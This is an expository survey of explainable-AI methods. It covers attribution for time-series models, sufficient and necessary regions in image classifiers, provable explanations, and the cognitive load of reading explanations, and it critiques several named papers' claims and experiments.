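*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* argues that autocorrelation undermines most attribution scores for time series. An early value affects later ones, so it can help predict the model's output even if the model never uses it. The paper argues that a faithful score should count only a value's direct effect on the output.

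The paper's example is a series of two values, where x₂ = δx₁ + noise. Model A forecasts βx₂ and ignores x₁, while model B forecasts βx₂ + γx₁. The proof concerns scores that measure how far knowing x₁ moves the expected output, on average:

$$\Phi_1 = \mathbb{E}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_1] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\,\Bigr|$$

For model A, the score is |βδ| times the average distance of x₁ from its mean. It is not zero, because x₁ helps predict x₂. For model B, the factor is |βδ + γ|. If β = 1, δ = 0.5 and γ = −1, model A outputs x₂ and model B outputs x₂ − x₁, but both factors are 0.5. So a model that ignores x₁ gets the same score as one that subtracts it.

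The proof is correct, but many methods don't compute this score. TimeSHAP replaces x₁ with its average and leaves x₂ unchanged, which can't change the output of model A. The paper claims that SHAP and TimeSHAP must give x₁ credit in model A. That is true of SHAP with conditional masking, but x₁ gets a TimeSHAP score of zero in the paper's own experiment.

The experiment also includes a model C, βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁), for data without noise. In such data x₂ always equals δx₁, so the term in brackets is zero and models A and C give the same forecasts on all real inputs. The paper therefore requires a score of zero for x₁ in both models. The table shows the scores that some of the methods gave x₁.

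| Method | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required score | 0 | above 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

TimeSHAP passes the test of direct and indirect effects and fails only on model C, because masking x₁ alone creates inputs that never occur in the data. ShapTime, another adaptation of SHAP, fails on model A, with a score of 1.27. FIT makes the opposite error and misses the real direct effect in model B. Its two correct zeros are not very informative, since a method that always returned zero would also get them right.

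The paper did not test TIME, but we can work out its results. Swapping x₁ between series leaves the output of model A unchanged, so the argument about indirect effects doesn't apply to it. In model C, the swap breaks the link between x₁ and x₂ and raises the error, so TIME would assign importance to x₁, as TimeSHAP does.

It's also debatable whether x₁ should score zero for model C. The formula contains x₁, so x₁ would affect forecasts if a faulty sensor broke the usual pattern. The paper defines a direct effect as one that remains when all the other inputs are known. Without noise, x₁ also determines x₂, so by this definition x₂ has no direct effect either and both inputs would score zero. The same question came up in the choice between marginal and conditional masking.

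Indirect effects can also be what someone wants to know about. If a flood model's only input is the current river level, yesterday's rain has no direct effect on its forecast, but the rain may be why the level is high. The rain should be part of the explanation for a resident who asks why a flood is coming, but not for an engineer who is checking the model.

The paper proposes a separate score for each combination of input variable, forecast variable and delay, but leaves open how to calculate it. Tunyi offers one approach, KARMA, which first finds how many recent time steps a model needs. In a model that forecast air pollution in Beijing from 24 time steps, replacing all but the last four changed the forecasts very little on average. A small average change can hide a few cases in which an old value mattered, so Tunyi's term for the older steps' scores, "certified zeros", is too strong.

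KARMA then divides each variable into a few ranges and estimates how the forecast depends on those four steps. With 11 variables and three ranges each, there are 3^44 (about 10^21) possible histories over four steps, so real data can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Tunyi reports that KARMA still recovered known dependencies in synthetic data better than TimeSHAP.

### Testing explanations of time series

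One way to test an explanation is to plant a signal in artificial data and check whether the explanation gives it high scores. *xaitimesynth* (2026) is a Python package for such tests. For its own tests, *AnchorMoE* (2026) adds short patterns, such as square waves, to series of 128 noisy time steps and marks their positions. A good explanation should rank the marked steps above the rest.

The weakness of this test is that the model may have learned to use something other than what the answer key marks as correct. In one of the *AnchorMoE* datasets, a weak shift along a whole channel also depends on the class, but the answer key doesn't include it. An explanation that correctly showed a model using this shift would score lower. *TimeSAE* (2026) has the same problem. It uses real heart recordings and treats the QRS interval, the sharp spike in each beat, as the right answer, but the model may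 not be using the part of the beat that a cardiologist would.

Masking inputs tests directly whether a model relies on them. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) masked time steps in 30 sales series and found that forecasts got worse much faster when it chose the steps by attribution score than when it chose them at random. However, the average advantage is a poor guide to any particular series, because the standard deviation of the advantage across series was about as large as its mean. If the advantage were normally distributed, the scores would do worse than random on roughly one series in six.

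Retraining avoids testing a model on masked inputs unlike those it was trained on. *AnchorMoE* keeps the 20% of time steps with the highest scores, masks the rest, and trains a new classifier on the masked data. As with TIME's intensive-care check, good performance shows that those steps contain useful information, but not that the original model relied on them.

When a model has several outputs, a test also has to measure the one being explained. Lan and colleagues' video model predicts the type of action and when it starts and ends. When the researchers replaced nearby frames, explanations of the action score were almost useless for predicting how far the start or end would move, with correlations between −0.27 and 0.07. Explanations of the start and end times did better, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.53.

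Most recent comparisons are by researchers proposing a new method. *TimeSliver* (Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) reports an 11% advantage over other methods on seven datasets, and says that the quality of post-hoc explanations often varies greatly between datasets. But TimeSliver is a new classifier designed to be easy to explain, so it can't explain a model already in use. *NVExplain* (2026) criticises TimeSHAP's scores for a weather model as fragmented and noisy, and its own scores are much smoother. Smooth scores are easier to read, but they are more faithful only if the model uses the past smoothly.

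*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests each explanation with two ways of removing data. Its method scores meaningful regions, such as the parts of a heartbeat, and replaces missing ones with realistic generated signals. On synthetic data, its faithfulness was 0.87 when the test also used realistic replacements, but −0.18 when it used unrealistic ones. On heart recordings, the figures were 0.83 and 0.37. The realistic test probably helps GRAIL because both mask data in similar ways. It therefore seems sensible to test an explanation of a particular series on that series with both kinds of replacement before relying on it.

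## Which regions of an image are enough for a decision

An explanation of where an image classifier "looked" can take any of three forms. A heatmap colours every pixel or patch by its attribution score. A region is sufficient if the model's decision stays the same when we mask everything else, and necessary if masking the region changes the decision. The three can highlight different parts of the same photograph.

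### Two models with the same heatmap

Suppose two classifiers both label a photograph "goldfinch", and only the bird's head and wing affect their confidence in that label. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Parts left unmasked | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Head | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Wing | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) define a minimal sufficient explanation as a region that keeps at least 90% of the model's original confidence and contains no smaller region that also does. Because each region is compared only with the smaller regions inside it, one minimal region can be much larger than another.

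The threshold here is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. For model A, the head and the wing are each a minimal sufficient explanation. Neither is necessary, because the other is still sufficient when one is masked. Model B needs both parts, so each is necessary and the only minimal sufficient explanation contains both.

The Shapley values are 0.46 for the head and 0.44 for the wing in both models. The two heatmaps are identical, even though model A needs only one of the two parts and model B needs both. Masking one part at a time produces different heatmaps for the two models, but it gives the head 0.05 and the wing 0.03 in model A, which wrongly suggests that the bird hardly matters to the prediction. The pairwise interaction is more informative. It is −0.82 for model A, where the parts are redundant, and +0.90 for model B, where they are synergistic.

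### Structured Attention Graphs

To find sufficient regions in real photographs, Shitole and colleagues divide each image into a grid of 7 × 7 patches. Even this coarse grid has 2^49 possible regions, over 500 trillion, so they use a beam search, which keeps only the w most promising regions at each step:

1. Take the w patches that score highest on an ordinary heatmap, and treat each as a region.
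2. Extend each region by one patch, trying the 15 highest-scoring patches that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the model on all the candidates and keep the w regions with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat until the regions reach 90% of the original confidence.

They ran this search with w between 3 and 15 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The classifier was VGG, an older convolutional neural network (CNN). For 80% of the images, they found a sufficient region of ten patches or fewer, about 20% of the picture. They also tried adding patches in the order given by Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method that uses activity in one of a network's later layers. This found a sufficient region that small for only about half of the images. The search had an advantage because it could check the model's confidence at every step.

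The paper's main claim is that images often have several sufficient regions. With w = 15, it reports an average of 1.9 regions per image if they may not share any patches, and 4.5 if any two may share one. But it also reports that, under the stricter rule, 79% of the images had only one region and 18% had two to five. These percentages are inconsistent with the average of 1.9, which would require a few images to have more than twenty separate regions each. The reported variance of about 1 rules that out. The breakdown still supports the weaker claim that a substantial minority of images have more than one sufficient region.

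A Structured Attention Graph displays these regions. It starts with three sufficient regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each one, it shows what remains after deleting any single patch, along with the model's new confidence. It expands each of these smaller regions in the same way, unless the model's confidence is below 40%.

One graph shows why VGG labelled a photograph of a seashore "shopping cart". A fence on the beach resembled a cart, and the water reflected it. The model's confidence was over 83% when both the fence and its reflection were visible, and 52% when only the fence was. The reflection alone was not enough for the label. A heatmap could have highlighted both areas but could not have shown how they combined to affect the model's confidence.

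### Convolutional networks and transformers

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, applied the same search to 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet images, blurring the masked patches. They also counted sub-explanations, which are smaller regions inside a minimal sufficient explanation. The last column of the table includes only sub-explanations that kept at least half of the model's original confidence.

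| Network | Sufficient regions per image | Patches per region | Sub-explanations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (older CNN) | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2 (same design, newer training) | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T (CNN with ideas from transformers) | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate a CNN | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

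Jiang and colleagues describe two ways a network can handle missing evidence. Like model A, a disjunctive network needs only a few patches and can use any of several combinations of them. A compositional network builds confidence from many patches, so losing one lowers the confidence only a little. They find that most CNNs, and transformers that learned from a CNN, are more disjunctive, while ordinary transformers are more compositional.

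The number of regions separates the networks less clearly, since ordinary transformers have fewer regions than newer CNNs but more than older CNNs. The number of sub-explanations also depends partly on region size, because a region of eight patches contains 254 smaller regions and a region of six contains only 62.

Region size doesn't explain why the two families differ in their number of sub-explanations. Jiang and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt with small filters and then changed only its normalization, the step that rescales signals inside the network. Replacing layer normalization with batch normalization left the average region at about 6.5 patches but reduced the sub-explanations from 3,090 to 673. The same change in a version of Swin-T removed almost 80% of them. Reducing how much of the image each unit sees removed only about 40%. The difference between the families therefore seems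 to come more from normalization than from attention. Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalization, which rescales each internal feature separately, allows a few strong features to dominate.

They don't conclude that either behaviour is better. Compositional networks may be harder to fool by changing a few details, while disjunctive ones may stay confident when something blocks part of the view.

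### Causal definitions

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) derives sufficient regions from the theory of actual causality, which concerns whether one particular event caused another. Its causal model has a variable for each pixel, either masked or unmasked, and an output that records whether the label is the same as for the full image. Masking one pixel doesn't change any other, so the theory can be applied by masking pixels and checking whether the label stays the same. "Causal" therefore refers to what changes the classifier's output, not to causes in the photographed scene.

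A sufficient explanation in this sense is a minimal set of pixels that keeps the original label. A region can qualify even if the model's confidence falls from 95% to 30%, as long as no other class scores higher. This is a much weaker requirement than keeping 90% of the confidence.

If the model gives a fully masked image the same label as the original, the sufficient explanation is the empty set. The definition therefore works poorly for labels that mean something is absent. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues note in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) that masking can help locate a tumour but is less informative when the model predicts there is none.

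Kelly and colleagues also use complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary. The region must keep the label by itself, masking it must change the label, and no smaller region inside it may meet both conditions. If we assume that the label is "goldfinch" whenever confidence is above 0.5, the definitions give these answers for the two bird models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
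| Minimal sufficient regions | Head; wing | Head and wing together |
| Minimal necessary regions | Head and wing together | Head; wing |
| Complete explanation | Head and wing together | Head and wing together |
| Responsibility of each part | 1 | 1/2 |

The complete explanation includes all the evidence, but it is the same for both models, as are the Shapley values. Only the separate lists of sufficient or necessary regions show whether the parts are alternatives.

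The last row shows the degree of sufficient responsibility of each pixel or part, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains it, or 0 if there is none. A part that is enough by itself gets 1, and a part that needs nine others gets 1/10.

Chockler and colleagues' description of their algorithm doesn't match this definition. The description gives each part a responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other parts we have to mask before this one becomes necessary. That formula would reverse the scores in the table, giving each part 1/2 in model A and 1 in model B. Their worked example follows the definition instead, giving 0.5 to each of two areas that the model needs together.

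### ReX

Checking whether a given set of pixels is a sufficient explanation is computationally intractable in general, because any of its subsets might also be enough. Chockler and colleagues' tool ReX (unrelated to Liu and Zhang's method of the same name) therefore looks for an approximate answer. It cuts the image at random into four rectangles and tests the model on their combinations. It then divides each rectangle that kept the label into four smaller ones, and continues until the rectangles contain fewer than ten pixels. By default, it repeats the procedure from 20 random starting cuts and averages each pixel's responsibility scores. Finally, it adds pixels to a masked image in order of responsibility until the model gives the original label again.

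To compare ReX with other methods, Chockler and colleagues ranked the pixels by each method's scores and applied the same final step. The table shows the average share of an ImageNet picture that each method needed.

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3% | 2.9% | 16.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9% | 3.4% | 62.8% |
| LIME | 6.5% | 4.9% | 22.5% |
| KernelSHAP | 66.9% | 43.6% | 54.8% |

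ReX found the smallest regions in every case. The paper's headline figure of 3–5% of the image applies only to the two CNNs, while the transformer's regions covered 14–22% across the four datasets. All the methods ran with their default settings, which may have hurt KernelSHAP because it needs a very large sample to score individual pixels. A small region shows only that a method ranked enough of the right pixels first.

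Deletion tests are also harder to interpret when an image has several sufficient regions. ReX found four in a photograph of a starfish. Its ranking scored 0.97, a very good result, in a test that added pixels to a masked image. In the deletion test, which removed pixels from the original and where lower is supposed to be better, it scored 0.32, compared with 0.1 for a photograph of a bison with one sufficient region. The model's confidence in the starfish stayed high because the other regions were still visible. Chockler and colleagues conclude that deletion scores don't measure the quality of an explanation.

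Comparing the two photographs by their deletion scores is misleading, but the scores can still be useful for comparing two rankings of the patches in the same image. A ranking does well at insertion if it completes one sufficient region before starting the next. It does well at deletion if it begins with a crucial patch from each sufficient region, because together those patches form a small necessary region. The two tests favor different orders, so there may be no single ranking that is best at both.

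### How the choice of segments affects the answer

Methods that work with patches or segments can only return combinations of them. If a model needs only a bird's eye, and the eye lies where four patches meet, the sufficient region contains all four patches and may look like the whole head. If a segmentation program treats the bird as one segment, no explanation can separate its head from its wing, and the two sufficient regions of model A become one.

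Segments can also fail to match anything meaningful in the image. Chockler and colleagues cite a brain-scan study by several members of their group, where medically meaningless segments made LIME's explanations worse. Their own random rectangles have a similar problem in any single round. If the important area is in the centre and the cuts cross there, all four rectangles are equally responsible. Averaging over many different cuts solves this.

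Smaller pieces are not always better. Each of 49 patches is large enough to contain something recognisable, while a search over individual pixels has many more chances to find a pattern that happens to trigger the label. Jiang and colleagues keep the grid coarse for this reason. A sensible check is to repeat an explanation with a different grid or segmentation and see which parts remain.

### Groups of interacting pixels

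A sufficient region need not contain any interactions, since a model that only adds up evidence also needs enough of it to reach a threshold. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, look for groups of pixels that interact. Their method uses the Hessian, the table of the model's second derivatives for all pairs of pixels. As with Integrated Hessians, the network's ReLU units need smoothing first. The method then builds each group as follows:

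1. Divide the image into segments with Segment Anything (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model.
2. Within a segment, start from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score.
3. Add the pixels whose second derivative with the starting pixel is above a threshold, preferably within the same segment.
4. If the group is still below its maximum size, which is 2,000 for ImageNet, continue from the pixel with the strongest interaction.

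H-Sets does this for five groups and then scores each one. The score is the sum of the model's sensitivity to randomly chosen subsets of the group, measured along a path from a baseline image to the actual image.

As written, the threshold in H-Sets selects only positive second derivatives, so the method ignores pairs of pixels that interact negatively, as pixels typically do when each makes the other redundant. The score for a group also adds the contributions of all its subsets as positive amounts, whereas a Möbius coefficient subtracts the effects of smaller groups. The score therefore includes what the pixels contribute separately, even though the paper presents it as the interaction effect.

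MoXI, which Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera introduced in 2024, works with patches instead of pixels. It selects patches greedily, each time adding the one that contributes most in combination with those already selected, or it removes patches from the full image in a similar way. This accounts for interactions without testing every combination. With 49 patches, trying every remaining patch at each step takes at most 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 model runs. However, any greedy search can overlook two patches that have an effect only together, because neither looks useful at first.

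Mehrotra and colleagues compared both methods on ImageNet and on CUB, a dataset of bird species. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates based on neighbouring pixels and measured how quickly accuracy fell. The table averages their results over four CNNs, and higher scores are better. Archipelago is an earlier method that scores groups of segments.

| Method | ImageNet | Birds |
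|---|---|---|
| H-Sets | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| H-Sets with random starting pixels | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| MoXI | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Archipelago | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.60 |

H-Sets came first on both datasets. On birds, however, Integrated Gradients was close behind, although it scores pixels one at a time, and it beat H-Sets when H-Sets started from random pixels. Much of the result therefore seems to come from using Integrated Gradients to choose the starting pixels. The evidence that interactions help is stronger on ImageNet, where H-Sets beat Integrated Gradients on average even with random starting pixels.

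The choice of segmentation mattered less than the starting pixels. Without segments, the average score of H-Sets fell from 0.63 to 0.59 on birds and from 0.34 to 0.32 on ImageNet, though in some networks it didn't fall.

### The least core

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, study regions that support a label when most of the image is masked but lower its score in the full image. They call a region a contextual distractor if adding it to the rest of the image lowers the label's score. Shapley values can give such a region positive credit because they average its effect over masked images, including some in which it raises the score.

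As an alternative, they propose the least core, another idea from game theory. Like Shapley values, its scores x must add up to the output for the full image. In addition, every coalition should receive at least what it achieves by itself. This is often impossible, so the method allows each coalition a shortfall of up to ε and makes ε as small as it can:

$$\min_{x,\ \varepsilon \ge 0}\ \varepsilon \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N), \qquad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } S \subseteq N$$

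Suppose an image of a cat contains two informative parts and a red marker. These are invented scores for the label "cat":

| Cat parts unmasked | Without marker | With marker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| One | 4 | 6 |
| Both | 10 | 8 |

The marker adds 2 when at most one cat part is visible and subtracts 2 when both are. Its Shapley value is (2 + 2 − 2) / 3 ≈ 0.67. In the least core, the scores of the two cat parts must sum to at least 10 − ε, and the marker's score must be at least 2 − ε. All three scores must sum to 8, so ε must be at least 2. With ε = 2, the only solution gives 4 to each cat part and 0 to the marker.

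Nagarajan and colleagues trained a network to tell dogs, cats and birds apart, with a red marker on every dog image and on 30% of the cat images. On cat images, the marker tended to raise the "cat" score when little else was visible and lower it when the other evidence was strong. For most of 100 cat images, the marker received more credit under Shapley values than under the least core.

They also found distractors in ordinary photographs. In a picture of a stove, adding the fire to a partly masked image that already showed strong evidence lowered the "stove" score from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire had a Shapley value of 3.60 and a least-core score of 0.85. For a flag on a flagpole, the score fell from 9.87 to 7.05, with a Shapley value of 3.76 and a least-core score of 1.77. The least-core scores for these regions were lower than the Shapley values but still positive.

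The evidence is weaker than the theory. For the ordinary photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues kept only regions that already helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones, so the results don't show how common distractors are. The marker experiment used 64 patches, which form far too many coalitions to check, so they sampled 6,400, including each patch with a probability of one half. Their proof that the least core limits a distractor's credit relies on the coalition containing the full image without the distractor, which this kind of sampling would almost never include. They also cite a companion paper which found that sampling can make harmful features harder to identify.

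A simpler test of a suspected region is to run the model with and without it and see whether removing it raises the score. This takes two model runs and follows directly from the definition of a contextual distractor. The least core could still help find regions to test, but to be worth using it would have to do so better than masking each segment in turn.

### Explanations with guarantees

The searches above test a region on one or a few masked images. Some methods guarantee that a region is sufficient in a broader sense.

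A conformal explainer uses a set of calibration images to control how often its explanations fail. Suppose we have 99 such images and a heatmap method that ranks their pixels. For each image, we record the smallest share of top-ranked pixels at which the model gives its original label and keeps giving it as more pixels are added. We sort these shares from smallest to largest and take the 90th. If we keep that share of top-ranked pixels in a new image from the same source, the model will give its original label with at least 90% probability. This guarantee holds for any model and any heatmap, although a poor heatmap will require a large share of the image.

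The guarantee holds on average over images, so we can't use it to determine whether the explanation of a particular image is one of the failures. It also may not hold if new images come from a different source, such as another hospital's scanner, and it covers only the replacement values used in calibration.

A provable sufficient explanation is a set of pixels in one image whose values guarantee the network's label, however the other pixels vary within a given range. Finding one requires a verifier, a program that can prove statements about a network's output for every input in a range. We start with every pixel fixed at its original value. We then free one pixel at a time and use the verifier to check whether any values of the free pixels in that range could change the label. If not, the pixel stays free, and otherwise we fix it again. The pixels that are still fixed at the end form the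 explanation. Anchors has a similar goal, but it uses random samples to estimate how often the label stays the same.

These proofs are slow for large networks, and they usually cover only small changes to the free pixels, which remain visible in nearly their original form. A provable explanation therefore identifies pixels that the label depends on when the rest of the image varies slightly, but it doesn't show that the model would recognise the object from those pixels alone. If no small change anywhere in the image can alter the label, the explanation contains no pixels.

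Requiring the decision to hold for any values of the other pixels would be much stricter. Chockler and colleagues rejected this version because they think it gives less intuitive explanations of images, citing the results of Anchors as evidence. But their choice makes sufficiency depend on the particular replacement used for the other pixels.

### Reasons or artefacts of masking

In one of Chockler and colleagues' examples, less than 1% of a photograph was enough for the model to label it "ladybug". Such results show that the region can produce the label under one kind of masking, but they don't establish why the model chose that label for the full photograph.

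What replaces the masked pixels affects how large a sufficient region has to be. Shitole and colleagues obtained their main results by setting masked pixels to zero. When they blurred them instead, more images had a sufficient region of any given size. They suspect that sharp edges around black areas interfere with classification. Blurring avoids those edges, but it leaves some information, such as a large blue area around a seabird, that may contribute to the prediction. In that case, the sufficient evidence includes the blurred background, but the explanation shows only the visible patch.

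The search can also produce artefacts. With w = 15, the beam search tests up to 225 regions at each step and keeps those with the highest confidence. It therefore favours regions that do unusually well under that mask, just as the best of many random guesses looks better than it is. Retesting the selected regions with a different replacement for the masked area would help identify these cases. Filling that area with parts of other images, as Ribeiro and colleagues do, is a stricter test than blurring it.

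Jiang and colleagues tested whether the regions that matter to one network also matter to others. They used one network's heatmap to reveal an image piece by piece and measured how another network responded. Heatmaps from older CNNs worked well for all types of network, but the older CNNs did much worse on heatmaps from ConvNeXt networks. This suggests that the regions older CNNs rely on contain features that other networks also recognise. However, all of these networks learned from ImageNet, so they may share shortcuts.

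Even a region that passes these tests may not be what the model relied on in the original image. In model A, the head is enough when the wing is hidden, but when both are visible, the network could be relying mostly on the wing. Masking the head in an otherwise complete image shows how much the prediction depends on it there. That image is also closer to an ordinary photograph, since objects often hide part of one another. Both tests are needed because a region can be sufficient without being necessary, and a necessary region may support the label only in combination with others.

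### Overlap with the object

Many papers check whether an explanation falls on the object named by the label. In a test on traffic signs, the features in provable sufficient explanations fell inside the annotated sign 93.33% of the time, compared with 60.36% for Anchors. This difference doesn't show that the provable explanations are more faithful, because their guarantee comes from the proof, which would be just as valid if the features were outside the sign.

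The problem with scoring an explanation by its overlap with the object is that the model may not use the object. In a well-known example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a classifier separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful explanation of that model highlights the snow and has little overlap with the animal. A method that always outlined the most prominent object, without running the classifier, would score much higher. Methods that build their explanations from object segments, as H-Sets does by default, also have an advantage.

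Chockler and colleagues write that a good explanation should reveal the information a model uses, even if it isn't intuitive to people. But they also count overlap with outlines drawn by people as a measure of quality, because it matches what people find acceptable. With ResNet50, 64% of ReX's region fell within the outline on one dataset, twice the share for Grad-CAM. On another, the share was 67% for Grad-CAM and 62% for ReX. If we already trusted the explanations, we could use these numbers to study the classifier, since a low overlap might reveal a shortcut. But we can't use them to show that the explanations are trustworthy in the first place.

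The location an explanation highlights is better evidence of whether the explanation is right when researchers have added the cue themselves and checked that the model responds to it. Nagarajan and colleagues did both with their red marker. If a dog image's label depended on the marker, an explanation that gave the marker no weight would be wrong, even if it outlined the dog neatly.

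## How much explanation a person can take in

With ten features, an explanation that scores every feature and every pair contains 55 numbers for a single prediction. Scoring every group of three as well raises the total to 175. Methods that keep only the strongest interactions can still return about 200. Such a list may be faithful, but someone still has to read it and work out what it implies.

### Working memory and chunks

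People use working memory to keep information in mind for a few seconds while they do something with it, such as add two prices. A cognitive chunk is information that a person holds in mind as one item. Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task requires.

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people repeated back lists of digits, letters or words. Most managed about seven items, and the limit depended more on the number of chunks than on the amount of information in each. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* with the letters CIAFBINSA, which are nine items for most people but three for someone who recognises the American agencies CIA, FBI and NSA. In 2001 Nelson Cowan reviewed experiments that kept people from rehearsing the items or combining them into larger chunks, and put the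 limit at about four chunks.

Miller's "seven plus or minus two" doesn't justify a rule for how many features to show. The number refers to chunks, and the size of a chunk depends on what the reader already knows. It also comes from tests in which people only had to repeat the items, whereas a reader of attribution scores has to compare or add them, which takes up some of the same capacity. On the other hand, an explanation usually stays on the screen, so the reader doesn't have to memorise it. A reader may have no trouble looking up one row in a table of twenty but get lost when combining five scores in their head.

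### Size, load and preference

Researchers can easily count the scores, rules or lines in an explanation, but the mental load also depends on the person and the task, so they have to measure it. They record how long people take and how many answers they get right, or ask how hard the task felt. The best-known questionnaire is the NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The original version weights the six ratings by how much each mattered for the task, but many researchers simply average them.

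These measures can give conflicting results. Someone who gives up quickly has a short response time and may report little effort. A long reading time can mean difficulty or interest. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, two clinicians spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP explanation and over 30 on one from another method, AraucanaXAI. We can't tell from the times alone whether the AraucanaXAI explanation was harder to understand or more interesting. *Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) therefore measured load and task performance separately in a study of 271 prospective physicians.

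In *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) question the common assumption that people find simpler rules more plausible. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* used people's responses to choose between models, and the simplicity measure that best matched those responses seemed to vary between datasets. Minimising the number of features therefore does not necessarily reduce cognitive load or produce explanations that people like.

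### The alien experiments

Lage and colleagues tested what makes an explanation slow to use. They wrote sets of rules by hand, similar to those a machine learning system might produce. The rules recommended food in one domain and medicine in the other. Under one rule, an alien who is calm, or who is nodding while it is sunny, will accept either spices or vegetables with grains. They used aliens so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge, and each question concerned a new alien.

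Participants did three tasks. In the simulation task, they used the rules to choose a recommendation. In the verification task, they checked whether a given recommendation fitted the rules. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether the recommendation suited it.

Each domain had three experiments:

- **Length:** the explanation had 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in the output of each rule.
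- **New concepts:** it used 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that recurred in the rules. The rules either defined each concept once and gave it a name, or spelled it out wherever it occurred.
- **Repetition:** each condition appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times.

Lage and colleagues recruited 150 people for each of the six experiments through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They analysed responses from 367 of the 900 people and excluded the rest, mainly for failing the practice questions. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the response time for correct answers.

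| Change to the explanation | Medicine | Food |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more output term | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more new concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Spelling concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

New concepts and naming them had statistically significant effects in both domains, while repetition had no significant effect in either. For length, the paper's text reports a significant effect only for food, but its table of p-values shows one only for medicine. The same mismatch occurs for several other results, so either the text or the table has probably swapped the two domains. This matters little because the estimates are similar.

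Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, or six per concept, while going from two lines to ten added only 8 or 9. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because participants needed every new concept to reach the answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. The six seconds therefore include time for an extra reasoning step as well as extra reading. The experiment also doesn't show that repetition adds no time, since going from two repetitions to five added an estimated 3 to 6 seconds, not far below the effect of length.

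The most surprising result is that naming a concept slowed people down. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) had predicted the opposite in the first version of the study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* They too found that people seemed to prefer one complicated line to several simple ones. Each named concept needs a line for its definition, and the explanations had three such lines on average, which would account for only about 3 of the 8 to 13 extra seconds. The rest may come from looking back and forth between the definition and the rule that uses it. The names didn't help either, as when "windy" stood for an alien that was checking the news or coughing.

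None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so harder explanations mostly slowed them down. The type of question did affect accuracy. In the length experiments, the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth to a quarter as high for counterfactual questions as for simulation questions. Counterfactual questions also took 9 to 21 seconds longer across all the experiments. The task a person has to do with an explanation can therefore matter as much as how complicated the explanation is.

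The results probably understate the difficulty for an average reader, since most of the people excluded had failed the practice questions. They also come from tests of rules rather than interaction scores, so we don't know whether each score would take a reader one second, like another line, or six, like a new concept. Our 55 scores would take about a minute at one second each, or five and a half minutes at six.

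### COGAM

*COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) estimates cognitive load from the shape of a chart, before anyone has read it. It starts from a generalized additive model, which can be accurate but is hard to take in because it has a curve for each feature. A sparse linear model, which gives a few features one weight each, is easier to read but less accurate. COGAM combines the two by keeping the most informative curves, replacing others with single weights, and dropping the rest.

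Research on reading graphs suggests that people divide a curve into separate trends wherever it changes direction. COGAM therefore counts a curve with three turning points as four visual chunks. A straight line counts as α chunks, and a weight drawn as a dot on a stalk, called a lollipop, counts as β. The estimated load is proportional to the total:

$$CL \propto \sum_{i \in \text{curves}} (\text{turning points}_i + 1) + \alpha \cdot \text{lines} + \beta \cdot \text{lollipops}$$

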